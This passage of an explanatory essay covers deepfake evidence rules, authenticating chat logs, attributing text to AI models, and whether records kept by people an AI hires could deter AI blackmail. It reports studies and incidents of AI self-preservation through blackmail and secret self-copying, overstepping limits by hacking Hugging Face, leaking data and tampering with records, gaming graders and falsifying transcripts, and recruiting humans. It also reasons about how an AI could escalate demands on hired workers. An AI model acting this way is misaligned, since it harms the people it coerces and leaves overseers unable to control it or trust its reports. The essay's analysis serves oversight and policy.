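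People's political views can affect whether they believe a recording more than its sound does. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined 106 popular comments on a fake audio clip, supposedly a leaked conversation between Sudan's General al-Burhan and a senior officer. It found that most of the distrust arose because the clip clashed with the commenters' political views. Some people believed the clip but rejected the story that came with it. A file on a politician may therefore persuade mainly his opponents.

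Courts usually scrutinize a bare claim of forgery more closely. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers tried unsuccessfully to dismiss a video as a possible deepfake (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025). Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, describes an Ontario judge who accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police footage was a deepfake. A failed claim can still help a principal. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) notes that it may delay the proceedings and force the other side into an expensive dispute between experts.

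### The proposed American rules

Under the current Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party says it is. A witness who was present when a recording was made can usually provide that evidence, so an accomplice could authenticate his own tape.

A working draft of a new Rule 901(c) would change this when the other side alleges that an item was fabricated with generative AI. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the challenger would first have to present evidence that could support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. According to the draft note, a witness's testimony would not ordinarily be enough at that point, because a good fake can fool someone who was present.

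A proposed list of facts that could support a challenge to the evidence includes missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody and the absence of the original file. A holder who emails himself a compressed copy and throws away the phone would give the principal several of these. The list also includes known use of generative AI tools by the person offering the evidence, which would apply to almost anyone whose file consists of conversations with an AI.

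Rule 707, a separate proposal, would cover AI output that a party offers as evidence without an expert witness. It could apply to a program that identifies a voice or attributes a text to a particular model. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended no action on it for now. The committee's redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result, and would require the party to notify the other side.

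Neither rule is in force. The committee held a panel on deepfakes on 15 October 2026, but five days later Brinsa reported that the committee had not approved Rule 901(c). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

Judges have seen few disputes over deepfakes, which is one reason for caution. In a January 2026 survey, 15 of 931 federal judges said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. That figure excludes any fakes that nobody questioned. One judge described a case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, which led to an indictment in Texas. Prosecutors later dropped the case, and a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that he used AI. An accomplice who offers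 recordings to the authorities in the hope of a pardon may also be tempted to falsify them.

### Making a chat log harder to dismiss

Text chats are the weakest form of evidence in a typical file. Anyone can type both sides of a conversation or alter a web page before taking a screenshot, and the result has no voice or face to examine. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, false claims of misinformation also worked best against text. Someone who works for an AI principal may have little evidence besides text chats, so he needs supporting records that he could not have created alone.

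The service that carried the messages may have records of which accounts exchanged them, when and from which internet addresses, and sometimes of what they said. These records don't prove who was using the accounts. The holder can often download his own account data, but a sceptic could say he edited it. It is better to get the records directly from the company, which investigators can do with a legal order but a newspaper has no power to demand.

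Providers may also delete the records before anyone asks for them. American investigators can require a company to keep its existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request, but they must first know which account to name. If a file comes out a year after the holder's death, the records may already be gone. Some services keep very little. In 2016 the messaging app Signal could give a US grand jury only the date an account was created and the date it last connected.

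To sign a message digitally, the sender's software combines the text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the text hasn't changed since. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed that exact text, but not that the text is true or that the key's owner signed it. Few principals would knowingly sign an order to commit a crime, but many email services automatically sign outgoing messages on behalf of their domain. A holder who saves the complete original email, including its hidden headers, may therefore be able to prove that it passed through the principal's email provider, which a screenshot can't prove.

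Signal lets the recipient check that a message came from the sender, but the recipient could have used the same keys to forge it. He can therefore be sure that the message is genuine but can't prove it cryptographically to a court.

A saved record of an ordinary web connection also can't prove what the website sent, because the browser and the website share keys that either could use to fake a conversation. With a system such as TLSNotary, a third party called the notary holds part of the user's key material during the connection, so the user can't forge the website's side alone. The notary can then sign a statement that the data came from a named server, without having read the data.

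Notarising a chat can prove that a server displayed a transcript during a particular session. It doesn't prove who wrote the messages, and someone who secretly controlled both accounts could get a valid proof of a conversation with himself. The notary could also conspire with the user. A holder can notarise an old chat as long as the server still displays it, which may no longer be the case once the other side deletes the account.

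Payment records show when money moved between two accounts, but not why. Fenech and Melvin Theuma agreed that large sums had changed hands but disagreed about what the money was for. Banks usually check their customers' identities, so their records may reveal who owns the paying account, or at least whose name the payer used. A public blockchain keeps a permanent record of each transfer, but the addresses on it don't identify anyone.

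These records are much stronger evidence together. If a message promises $412.37 for a delivery, exactly that amount arrives ten minutes later, and the courier's records show the parcel, a forger would have had to arrange all three. Rosenberg arranged false evidence with his second phone, and investigators still traced the calls.

### Tracing text to an AI model

If the principal is an AI, the holder may also want to show which model wrote the messages. The most precise method is a watermark, which the developer has to build in beforehand. In a 2023 design by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret rule labels part of the vocabulary "green" before each word, and the model is made more likely to pick green words. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-word passage written without the watermark should contain about 100 green words. It would contain 128 or more by chance about five times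 in 100,000.

A watermark shows that the text probably came from a system that used the secret rule. Its absence proves little, since many models have no watermark and paraphrasing can weaken one. Checking for a watermark also generally requires the rule, which the developer may not want to share.

If a text has no watermark, a classifier can look for a model's habits of wording and layout. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one to tell five chatbots apart. It was right 97.1% of the time on new responses, compared with 20% for guessing. But it always had to choose one of the five, so it would have attributed a text by a sixth model or a human to one of them. Developers have since replaced the models it learned from.

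A holder who is still in contact with the AI can test it with questions. *LLMmap* (2024), by Dario Pasquini and colleagues, identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight exchanges. The questions were chosen because models answer them differently, but they were unusual, so a capable AI principal might notice the test and refuse to answer or change its style.

Other tools only distinguish AI text from human writing, and their error rates vary widely. OpenAI's detector, released in 2023, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it within months. In 2024, Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues reported that their detector, *Binoculars*, caught more than 90% of ChatGPT samples while flagging only about one human text in 10,000. These rates may not hold for today's models or for short, informal chat messages.

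Even if investigators knew for certain which model wrote the incriminating messages, the holder could have asked it to write them and then claimed that it had sent them on its own initiative. Investigators therefore also need to know what prompted the text. The developer's logs might show this if the AI was running on the developer's systems. If it was a freely downloadable model running on rented computers, the developer would have no logs of the conversation, and investigators would have to start with the company that rented out the machines.

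## What AI models have done: blackmail in tests, hiring people, and the records left behind

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested whether AI models would use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Its study, *Agentic Misalignment*, gave each model the name Alex and access to the email system of an invented company. According to *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, a later test of smaller models, the emails revealed that a new executive was about to shut Alex down and was having an affair. Many of the models Anthropic tested sent him a veiled threat to expose the affair.

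The original study covered 16 models. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some of the other models used it much less often.

The models generally understood what they were doing. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of a model instructed to serve American interests. The model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but called this an ethical grey area and added that a shutdown would permanently end its ability to pursue its goal.

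The AI's position in this test was more like the accomplice's than the principal's, because the executive could have it wiped and its only protection was something it knew about him. In the best-known message from the 2025 study, the model warned him that the board and others would receive detailed documentation of his affair if he went ahead, but that the matter would stay confidential if he cancelled.

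The message is worded like an insurance file, but it doesn't mention a trigger. A wiped model can't send emails, so it would have to schedule them in advance or leave the documents with someone else. The blackmail reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues quote doesn't include such a plan either. The test counted a threatening email as blackmail whether or not the model could carry out the threat, so a model didn't need a working dead man's switch.

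### Whether the test was too contrived

The test designers gave the models few alternatives to blackmail. Fortune describes a version for Claude Opus 4 that offered only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. A human employee in this position would probably complain to somebody first. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten models could raise their concerns through an independently run channel. Their blackmail rate fell from 38.73% to 1.21%, so most of the blackmail seems to have been a last resort. Such a channel might be less useful to an AI principal, because reporting its own unauthorised project would probably put an end to the project.

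The 2025 study found some evidence against another possible explanation, that models resort to blackmail because they realise the executive is fictional. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. But the researchers didn't control which conclusion it reached, and a model already inclined towards blackmail may have been less likely to remark on how artificial the situation looked.

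Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in fiction often do. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This partly supports the critics, since a less theatrical test might have produced less blackmail. But if a real executive had a secret affair and planned to replace his AI system, the situation would look much like that story.

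Anthropic itself called a more extreme scenario, in which models could let an executive die, "extremely contrived". Its researchers defend such tests as a way to find failures before anyone gives AI agents more authority. The models often disobeyed direct commands not to cause harm, so unclear instructions alone do not explain the blackmail.

The 96% rate shows that Claude Opus 4 would nearly always choose blackmail under one set of conditions. It can't be used to estimate how often the model would blackmail a real employer, because nobody knows how often an agent at work learns a secret, faces a threat to its goal and has no acceptable alternative, all at the same time.

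### How newer models behave

Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly on the test, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. Kutasov and colleagues blame the earlier results on safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the model had to act by itself using tools such as email.

The first remedy was to train a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. This reduced the average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

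A score of zero can be misleading. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models, which did not have this training. Anthropic said it withheld Haiku 4.5's full results because the model often recognised the scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

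*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. Some of its good behaviour therefore depended on recognising the test, though 7% is still far below the rate for Claude Opus 4.

The evidence about other companies' newer models is thinner. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports no harmful actions in 48 runs of a blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario, with models from several companies. That is too few runs to rule out occasional blackmail, because a model that misbehaved in 6% of runs would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of showing no misbehavior in 48. It also concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

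A model that doesn't blackmail may still leak secrets. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers further trained a model on apparently harmless examples of AI agents at work. The resulting models blackmailed in at most 0.3% of runs but leaked information in 11% to 15.5%, while the baseline leaked in 4.6%. A leak could be worse than a threat for someone whose secrets an AI holds, because he gets no chance to prevent it.

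Lynch and colleagues also found troubling behaviour in new simulations. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. In another, it had been told to accept a shutdown gracefully, but when one came it copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make more copies. When told to remove the public backup, it took down the visible request and secretly created another copy.

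Gemini acted to preserve itself and did not threaten to release anything, but its strategy, like that of WikiLeaks, was to spread copies beyond anyone's control. Lynch and colleagues warn that their results can't be used to rank one company's models against another's, because they searched for interesting failures and tailored many scenarios to particular models.

### A marketplace where AI agents hire people

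In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder, Patricia Tani, launched RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for jobs in the physical world. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles and suggests jobs such as inspecting a shopfront or collecting a package. It holds payments in escrow until the worker has finished.

Many of these people may never have been paid. A reporter earned nothing in two days on RentAHuman (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). *RentAHuman Platform Review*, by speckx, describes a site full of bots that mainly wanted people to promote AI startups, which suggests that businesses with something to sell ran many of the bots.

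Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 jobs publicly listed on 20 February. The posters of 99 jobs used connections designed for software instead of the ordinary website. A person can use these connections too, but there were other signs of automation. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. Some listings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a program is more likely to make than a person.

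Some jobs seemed harmless. An account named "Clawdia" wanted an item delivered to a person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another offered $90 for a robot shell design and explained, "I need a body." Others looked like fraud. One poster wanted email accounts in bulk, another offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform, and a third offered $60 an hour for someone to impersonate another person in job interviews and daily meetings. One listing was for finding a named individual in San Francisco and contacting them in person.

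The number of abusive listings is uncertain. Mehta and Deshkumar describe six types of abuse that add up to 35 listings, but they also report that simple screening rules caught 51 abusive listings. Abusive listings probably make up between a tenth and a sixth of the total.

The paper gives direct evidence that people used the marketplace for abuse. Its evidence that AI agents went beyond what their owners wanted is weaker, and a person could have been behind those listings. No publicly known case shows an AI recruiting criminals and directing them for its own ends, although the means for an AI to hire people already exist.

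Many people applied for the suspicious jobs. There were 87 applications for a request for bulk email accounts, 72 for an offer related to the job impersonation, and 79 for a request for help with one-time security codes. These figures suggest that such a principal could find willing workers, but some applicants may not have understood what the job involved. The figures also don't measure how many people reported a listing or saved a copy in case of trouble.

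A worker would have had trouble telling whether a person or software was hiring him. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software connections. But each listing also carried an identifier that showed which type of connection the poster had used. RentAHuman's server assigned it, so it would be better evidence than a screenshot of the poster's name, though it couldn't prove that an AI had written the listing. At least 18 listings directed contact or payment to another service, where RentAHuman would have no record of what followed.

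In one real incident, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. According to Lynch and colleagues, the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. It did this without hiring anybody. The attack was not quite blackmail, because the agent published it instead of threatening to, and apparently had no secret to reveal.

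### An AI that coached a human helper

An AI can also get people to act for it without paying or threatening them. Lynch and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4.5 in a simulated version of Anthropic as an office assistant called Atlas. It found that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result and complained to more and more senior people. When they told it to drop the matter, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

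Atlas turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who shared its concerns. It sent her a link to the evidence, told her that outsiders were relying on the false result, and offered "every document, every timestamp, every message" if she decided to act. It also warned her about the risk to her job and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. She eventually posted a question on a channel shared with other companies, and Atlas helped her make it sound like routine curiosity.

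Another AI system played Jenny, so the simulation can't show how a real employee would respond. It does show that a model blocked from acting directly may look for a person to act in its place. Jenny's own copy of the messages would have left out Atlas's hidden reasoning, in which it had listed its possible human allies and described her as "scared but possibly willing to act".

Models also sometimes inform on the people they work for. In a second simulation, a startup founder wanted to hide from his investors a payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped him in some runs, but in another it sent the lawyer information from his laptop and warned the investors while he was away. Someone who gives instructions to an AI instead of a hired person may therefore still have to worry about an informer.

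### What the Hugging Face records settled

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

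From these records, investigators learned that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate through a shared message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. The investigators could follow individual agents from the moment those agents discovered the board. They identified one agent that handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, mostly for other cheating projects. They also identified the other agents that later coordinated the attack.

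The reasoning also revealed a motive that an outsider might not have guessed. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, and they wanted to learn how to fool an automated grader that they believed would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this grader, not to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in partly to help the others.

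At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but seemingly none in disguising their reasoning. One agent's reasoning raised the question of whether its thoughts were logged. This gives the reasoning some of the value as evidence of José Manuel Villarejo's private diaries, which prosecutors trusted because he had apparently written them for himself. But Lynch and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour.

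METR also checked how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the records covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Hugging Face staff separately reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers from the company's own logs. As with the phone records in Rodrigo Rosenberg's case, it helped that some of the evidence came from another organisation.

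### What the records left open

The agents developed a way to falsify transcripts, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments. METR might have missed more skilful falsification, but it thought that in that case it would also have seen some attempts of intermediate quality.

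The copy of the message board dates from 20 July. OpenAI says that agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the board by 19 July. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages in any important way, but couldn't rule it out. The agents also had reason to doubt what they read, because anyone could post under another's name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published keys for signing messages digitally. Even so, one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

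Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. About 5% of the attackers ran on the same model. METR found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

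OpenAI also limited the investigation by choosing the dates and agreeing with METR on seven questions. These didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. The investigators couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said it had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the report. The records are good evidence of what the agents did and why, but they cover only one week in July, and the investigators had them only because OpenAI agreed to share them.

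An AI may also damage someone else's records. In one simulation, the dishonest founder asked the model to clean up a file that listed the payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Files that an AI manages may therefore be unreliable as evidence, because the AI may be able to edit them.

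### Messages sent after an agent had stopped

Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case built something close to a dead man's switch. Each agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so none could watch the grading that followed. One agent proposed leaving behind a small program, which the agents called a "trip-wire". When the grader opened a certain file, the program would send information about the grader to the message board.

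The early versions had the usual problem of false alarms. Several agents set off the alarm by opening the file themselves while testing the program, and had to apologise to the others. The agent that first had the idea removed its own trip-wire shortly before submitting, because it judged that the risk of failing its task outweighed the benefit to the group. Others left theirs in place, although they knew they would never see the result. One trip-wire eventually sent back the beginning of the exact command that started the grader, after the agent that had built the trip-wire had submitted its answer.

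The trip-wires responded to an outside event rather than a missed check-in, and the agents used them to share information, not to deter anyone. But they show that AI agents can arrange for a message to go out after the agents themselves have stopped running. The blackmailing model in Anthropic's test would have needed to do this to carry out its threat.

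## Would recordings by hired people disarm an AI that blackmails them?

There is no publicly known case of an AI blackmailing people it has hired, so any answer is an inference from the theory of threats, past cases involving human principals, and the behaviour of AI models in tests.

Suppose an AI pays a courier to collect parcels, and he realises that they contain goods bought with stolen bank cards. When he tries to quit, the AI threatens to send the police his address, his payment records and the messages in which he agreed to carry on. The courier has kept a copy of everything the AI sent him. That copy might stop the AI from carrying out its threat, or help somebody find the AI and shut it down.

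### Whether the file would hold the AI back

By the earlier inequality, a file protects its owner if the principal expects to lose more by harming him than by leaving him alone. Killing an accomplice also stops him from testifying, but exposing the courier doesn't, because he can still offer his records to prosecutors after his arrest. He needs no dead man's switch, so the release probability, r, could be much higher than for a murdered accomplice. As long as the AI doesn't expose him, he has a reason to stay silent, which keeps t, the chance that he informs anyway, fairly low. A file works best when r is well above t. An AI could in principle hire a killer instead, and the courier would then need a working switch.

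Carrying out the threat is easier and less risky for an AI than for a human principal, who has to pay a killer and risks a murder charge. An AI can email the police for almost nothing, and no court can jail it. It may also gain by exposing the courier, because its other workers will then take similar threats more seriously. The courier can weaken his position by demanding money for his silence, although an AI with stolen funds may be willing to pay.

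How much the AI would lose if the file came out (D in the inequality) depends largely on where it runs. If it runs on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, and D is probably close to everything it has. If it is a freely downloadable model on rented computers, with copies elsewhere, losing one server may only slow it down. D also depends on the AI's aims, since an AI that mainly wants a job finished may not mind being switched off if another copy can finish it.

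D also excludes anything the AI expects to lose anyway. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that its developer will replace it next week whatever the courier does, a loss of 100 shrinks to 10. Anthropic's blackmail tests may illustrate this. A model that emailed a threat to the executive gave him written proof of blackmail, which would normally be reason enough to shut it down. But he was already about to shut it down, so the proof did it little further harm. The tests can't show whether a model with more to lose would have been more careful.

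If somebody shuts the AI down before it has sent anything, its threat may lapse, unless it has already scheduled the email or left the material with another worker. An AI could probably arrange this, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face got a message sent after the agent responsible had stopped running. The courier can't find out whether the AI has done so. Even if the threat lapses, the messages may survive in the developer's logs, where investigators would read about the courier's offences as well as the AI's.

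The file can deter the AI only if the AI knows about it and takes it seriously. An AI may have a complete record of its own messages, whereas a human principal may not remember what he said on a tape. The AI could then judge quite accurately what the courier could prove, and it might conclude that a chat log with no supporting records would convince nobody. The courier's claim that his sister has a copy would be as hard to verify as the same claim from any other accomplice.

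An AI with access to a hired person's phone or online accounts might learn of the file without being told about it, and might alter or delete the copies it could reach. It could also tell if the person was bluffing about having a file. Records held by a bank or phone company would be much harder for it to change.

All this assumes that the AI weighs its possible losses as a calculating criminal would. In the tests, blackmail became rare once models had another way to raise their concerns, so their conduct did not depend only on what they stood to lose. A file could plausibly neutralise a threat from an AI that runs in one place, expects to go on running and believes the evidence. It would be unreliable against an AI that has backups or faces replacement.

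### Whether the courier would inform

The courier can expose the AI only by admitting what he did. He would do so if, like the cheated businessman in the earlier bribery example, he stood to lose 20 on average by staying silent and 10 by informing and getting leniency.

The AI may also know something about him that isn't a crime, such as an affair, and prosecutors can't offer leniency for that. If exposure of the secret would cost him another 40, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI has arranged to have it released after a shutdown, informing costs 10 + 20 = 30, so he would now stay silent. To change his mind, the authorities would have to pay him more than 10, or convince him that they could act fast enough to bring the chance of release below 25%.

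If a hired person refuses to go on working, the AI may expose him anyway, so he has much less reason to stay silent. Blackmail therefore works best on someone who can put off exposure by doing one more job. But each job adds to the offences he would have to confess, so he is probably most likely to inform early on. An AI that began with harmless errands and kept each new demand small could get him past that early stage before he noticed.

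Complicity doesn't always stop people from reporting wrongdoing. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in their sample were complicit in what they reported. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, often alongside other motives, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. However, they drew the cases from lists of notable whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, so the sample can't show what share of guilty people come forward. It also consists mostly of employees of large organisations, who had more to lose professionally than a casual courier but usually had less wrongdoing to confess.

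### One informant among fifty

An AI that runs a large scheme through people has to keep all of them quiet. If each of 50 intermediaries has an independent 5% chance of informing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. With ten intermediaries it is 40%, and with fourteen it is just over 50%.

The 50 decisions are unlikely to be independent, though. The same AI chose all these people, perhaps because they were in debt or had criminal records, and it can reuse any threat that worked on the first few. They may also have read the same news story about an informant who went to prison. Suppose there is a 10% chance that conditions favour informants. If they do, each worker has a 41% chance of informing, and if they don't, each has a 1% chance. The average chance per worker is still 5%, but the chance of at least one informant falls to 46%.

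Once somebody has informed, the connection between workers may start to hurt the AI. If the workers hear of an arrest and expect prosecutors to reward only the first few who talk, many could come forward within days. But workers who have never met and know only their own instructions may not hear of the arrest, or may not realise that it concerns them.

One report may also achieve nothing. A courier who tells the local police that a computer is blackmailing him may sound confused, or like a thief making up an excuse. If he leaves out the computer, he is describing an ordinary parcel fraud worth a few hundred dollars. Fifty such reports could be filed in different towns or countries without anyone connecting them.

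Specialised offices have their own difficulties. Beri and Baker note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. The SEC didn't necessarily ignore the rest, since many tips are unhelpful and awards can come years later. But by one account they cite, only 30 to 50 employees sift the tips, which is 500 or more each per year.

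### What the authorities could do with his records

A worker who knows that his employer is an AI can tell the police so and save evidence of it. Some people take such jobs knowingly. On RentAHuman, one AI agent offered $100 for someone to stand in a crowded place with a sign that read "An AI paid me to hold this sign", according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. But an AI that hires people to commit crimes would have good reason to pose as a person. A courier it hired might then report a gang, and the police would look for a human boss who doesn't exist.

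Who can act on the courier's records also depends on what they identify. If they identify only an account, the service provider can close it, but the AI can open another. If they identify a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to find the conversation and stop the system. If they lead to a person, such as the one whose card paid for the server, the police can question him, so a payment reference could be more useful than a perfect transcript. He may be the real criminal or another victim whose card the AI used.

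California law gives people some guidance on where to take such a report. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact them. It also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, which must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

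The report has to explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident, and the courier would probably struggle to do that. The term covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which a courier can hardly know. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* lists extortion by an unsupervised model as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Blackmailing one man over stolen parcels falls far below that threshold.

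SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 the only publicly known developers of such models were OpenAI and xAI, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. LawAI adds that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless somebody has broken the law. The police could investigate the courier's case without SB 53, because fraud and extortion are crimes. But they would be looking for a human culprit and might not think to ask a developer to stop its model.

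The federal government had not filled the gap by the autumn of 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary accord on the safety of advanced models, which leading AI executives signed with President Trump on 29 September. Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. In practice the developer is often best able to act. It has good reason to stop a model that is committing crimes, but it may prefer to do so quietly. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so other workers might never learn that someone had already come forward.

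### Whom the whistleblower laws protect

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees. It forbids a developer to stop "covered employees" from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, or to punish them for doing so. Covered employees are those whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general law protects other employees when they report violations. Contractors have neither protection, and a California State Assembly analysis lists their removal from the whistleblower protections among the changes to the bill.

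The courier might argue that the developer had employed him through its AI. Even if a court agreed, the law would only stop the developer from punishing him, and the threat comes from the AI. The state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower, at most $10,000, would not deter an AI prepared to commit extortion.

SB 53 could still help him indirectly. He could send his records to a safety employee at the developer. If that employee reasonably believed that the records revealed a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, they could take them to the attorney general with legal protection. The employee may therefore be safer than he is. The AI might also find out first, for instance if the developer used the same model to sort its incoming messages.

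The federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is wider. This bipartisan US Senate bill, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover independent contractors and protect reports of any violation of federal law in the use of AI, with no minimum number of deaths. It defines an employer as any "person" in business who pays someone for work. A human operator who had set the AI up to hire couriers might well qualify. If nobody had authorised the payments, a court would have to decide whether the courier had an employer.

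Winning might not help him much either. The bill offers reinstatement, double back pay and compensation, but the courier doesn't want his job back. It protects lawful acts such as giving information to the police, but gives him no immunity for crimes he committed before that. Being blackmailed may not excuse those crimes, because the defence of duress in the United States and England generally requires a threat of death or serious injury, and a threat to reveal a secret is not enough.

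The bill was still before Congress in August 2026. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that two of its sponsors had proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. They object that the current proposals leave out unpaid outsiders who test AI systems. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) would extend the bill to anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal. That second change fits the courier's situation quite well, but he would still need an employer he could take to court.

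### Rewards and amnesty

Beri and Baker propose that an AI whistleblower office pay informants a share of any penalty. The SEC pays 10% to 30%, and they suggest the share may need to be higher for AI, because people in the industry could be giving up lucrative careers. They also recommend anonymous reporting, and witness protection for people who face threats of violence.

These ideas suit a company's employee better than an AI's courier. An AI has no lawful assets to fine, so the reward would have to come from the developer, the operator or public money. Workers would find it hard to stay anonymous if the AI had sent each of them different instructions, because a report that quoted its instructions would reveal who wrote it.

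A reward could also attract fraud. Beri and Baker warn that the reward must be smaller than the penalty, or a whistleblower and a wrongdoer could break the law together and split the profit. With AI, one person could do this alone by prompting a model to hire him for a crime and then reporting it.

Immunity for minor offences would be less open to this trick, because someone who has committed no crime gains nothing from immunity. Neither the federal bill nor the proposals by Gitau and colleagues or by Beri and Baker include immunity for crimes committed on an AI's orders, so the courier would have to negotiate with a prosecutor, as Melvin Theuma did in Malta. Theuma could offer the name of a rich businessman, but the courier might have only an account name and a claim that software gave the orders. A prosecutor can't put an AI on trial. The prosecutor could charge its developer or operator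 if the records showed negligence or intent, but a courier's messages would seldom show either.

### Human helpers as allies and as witnesses

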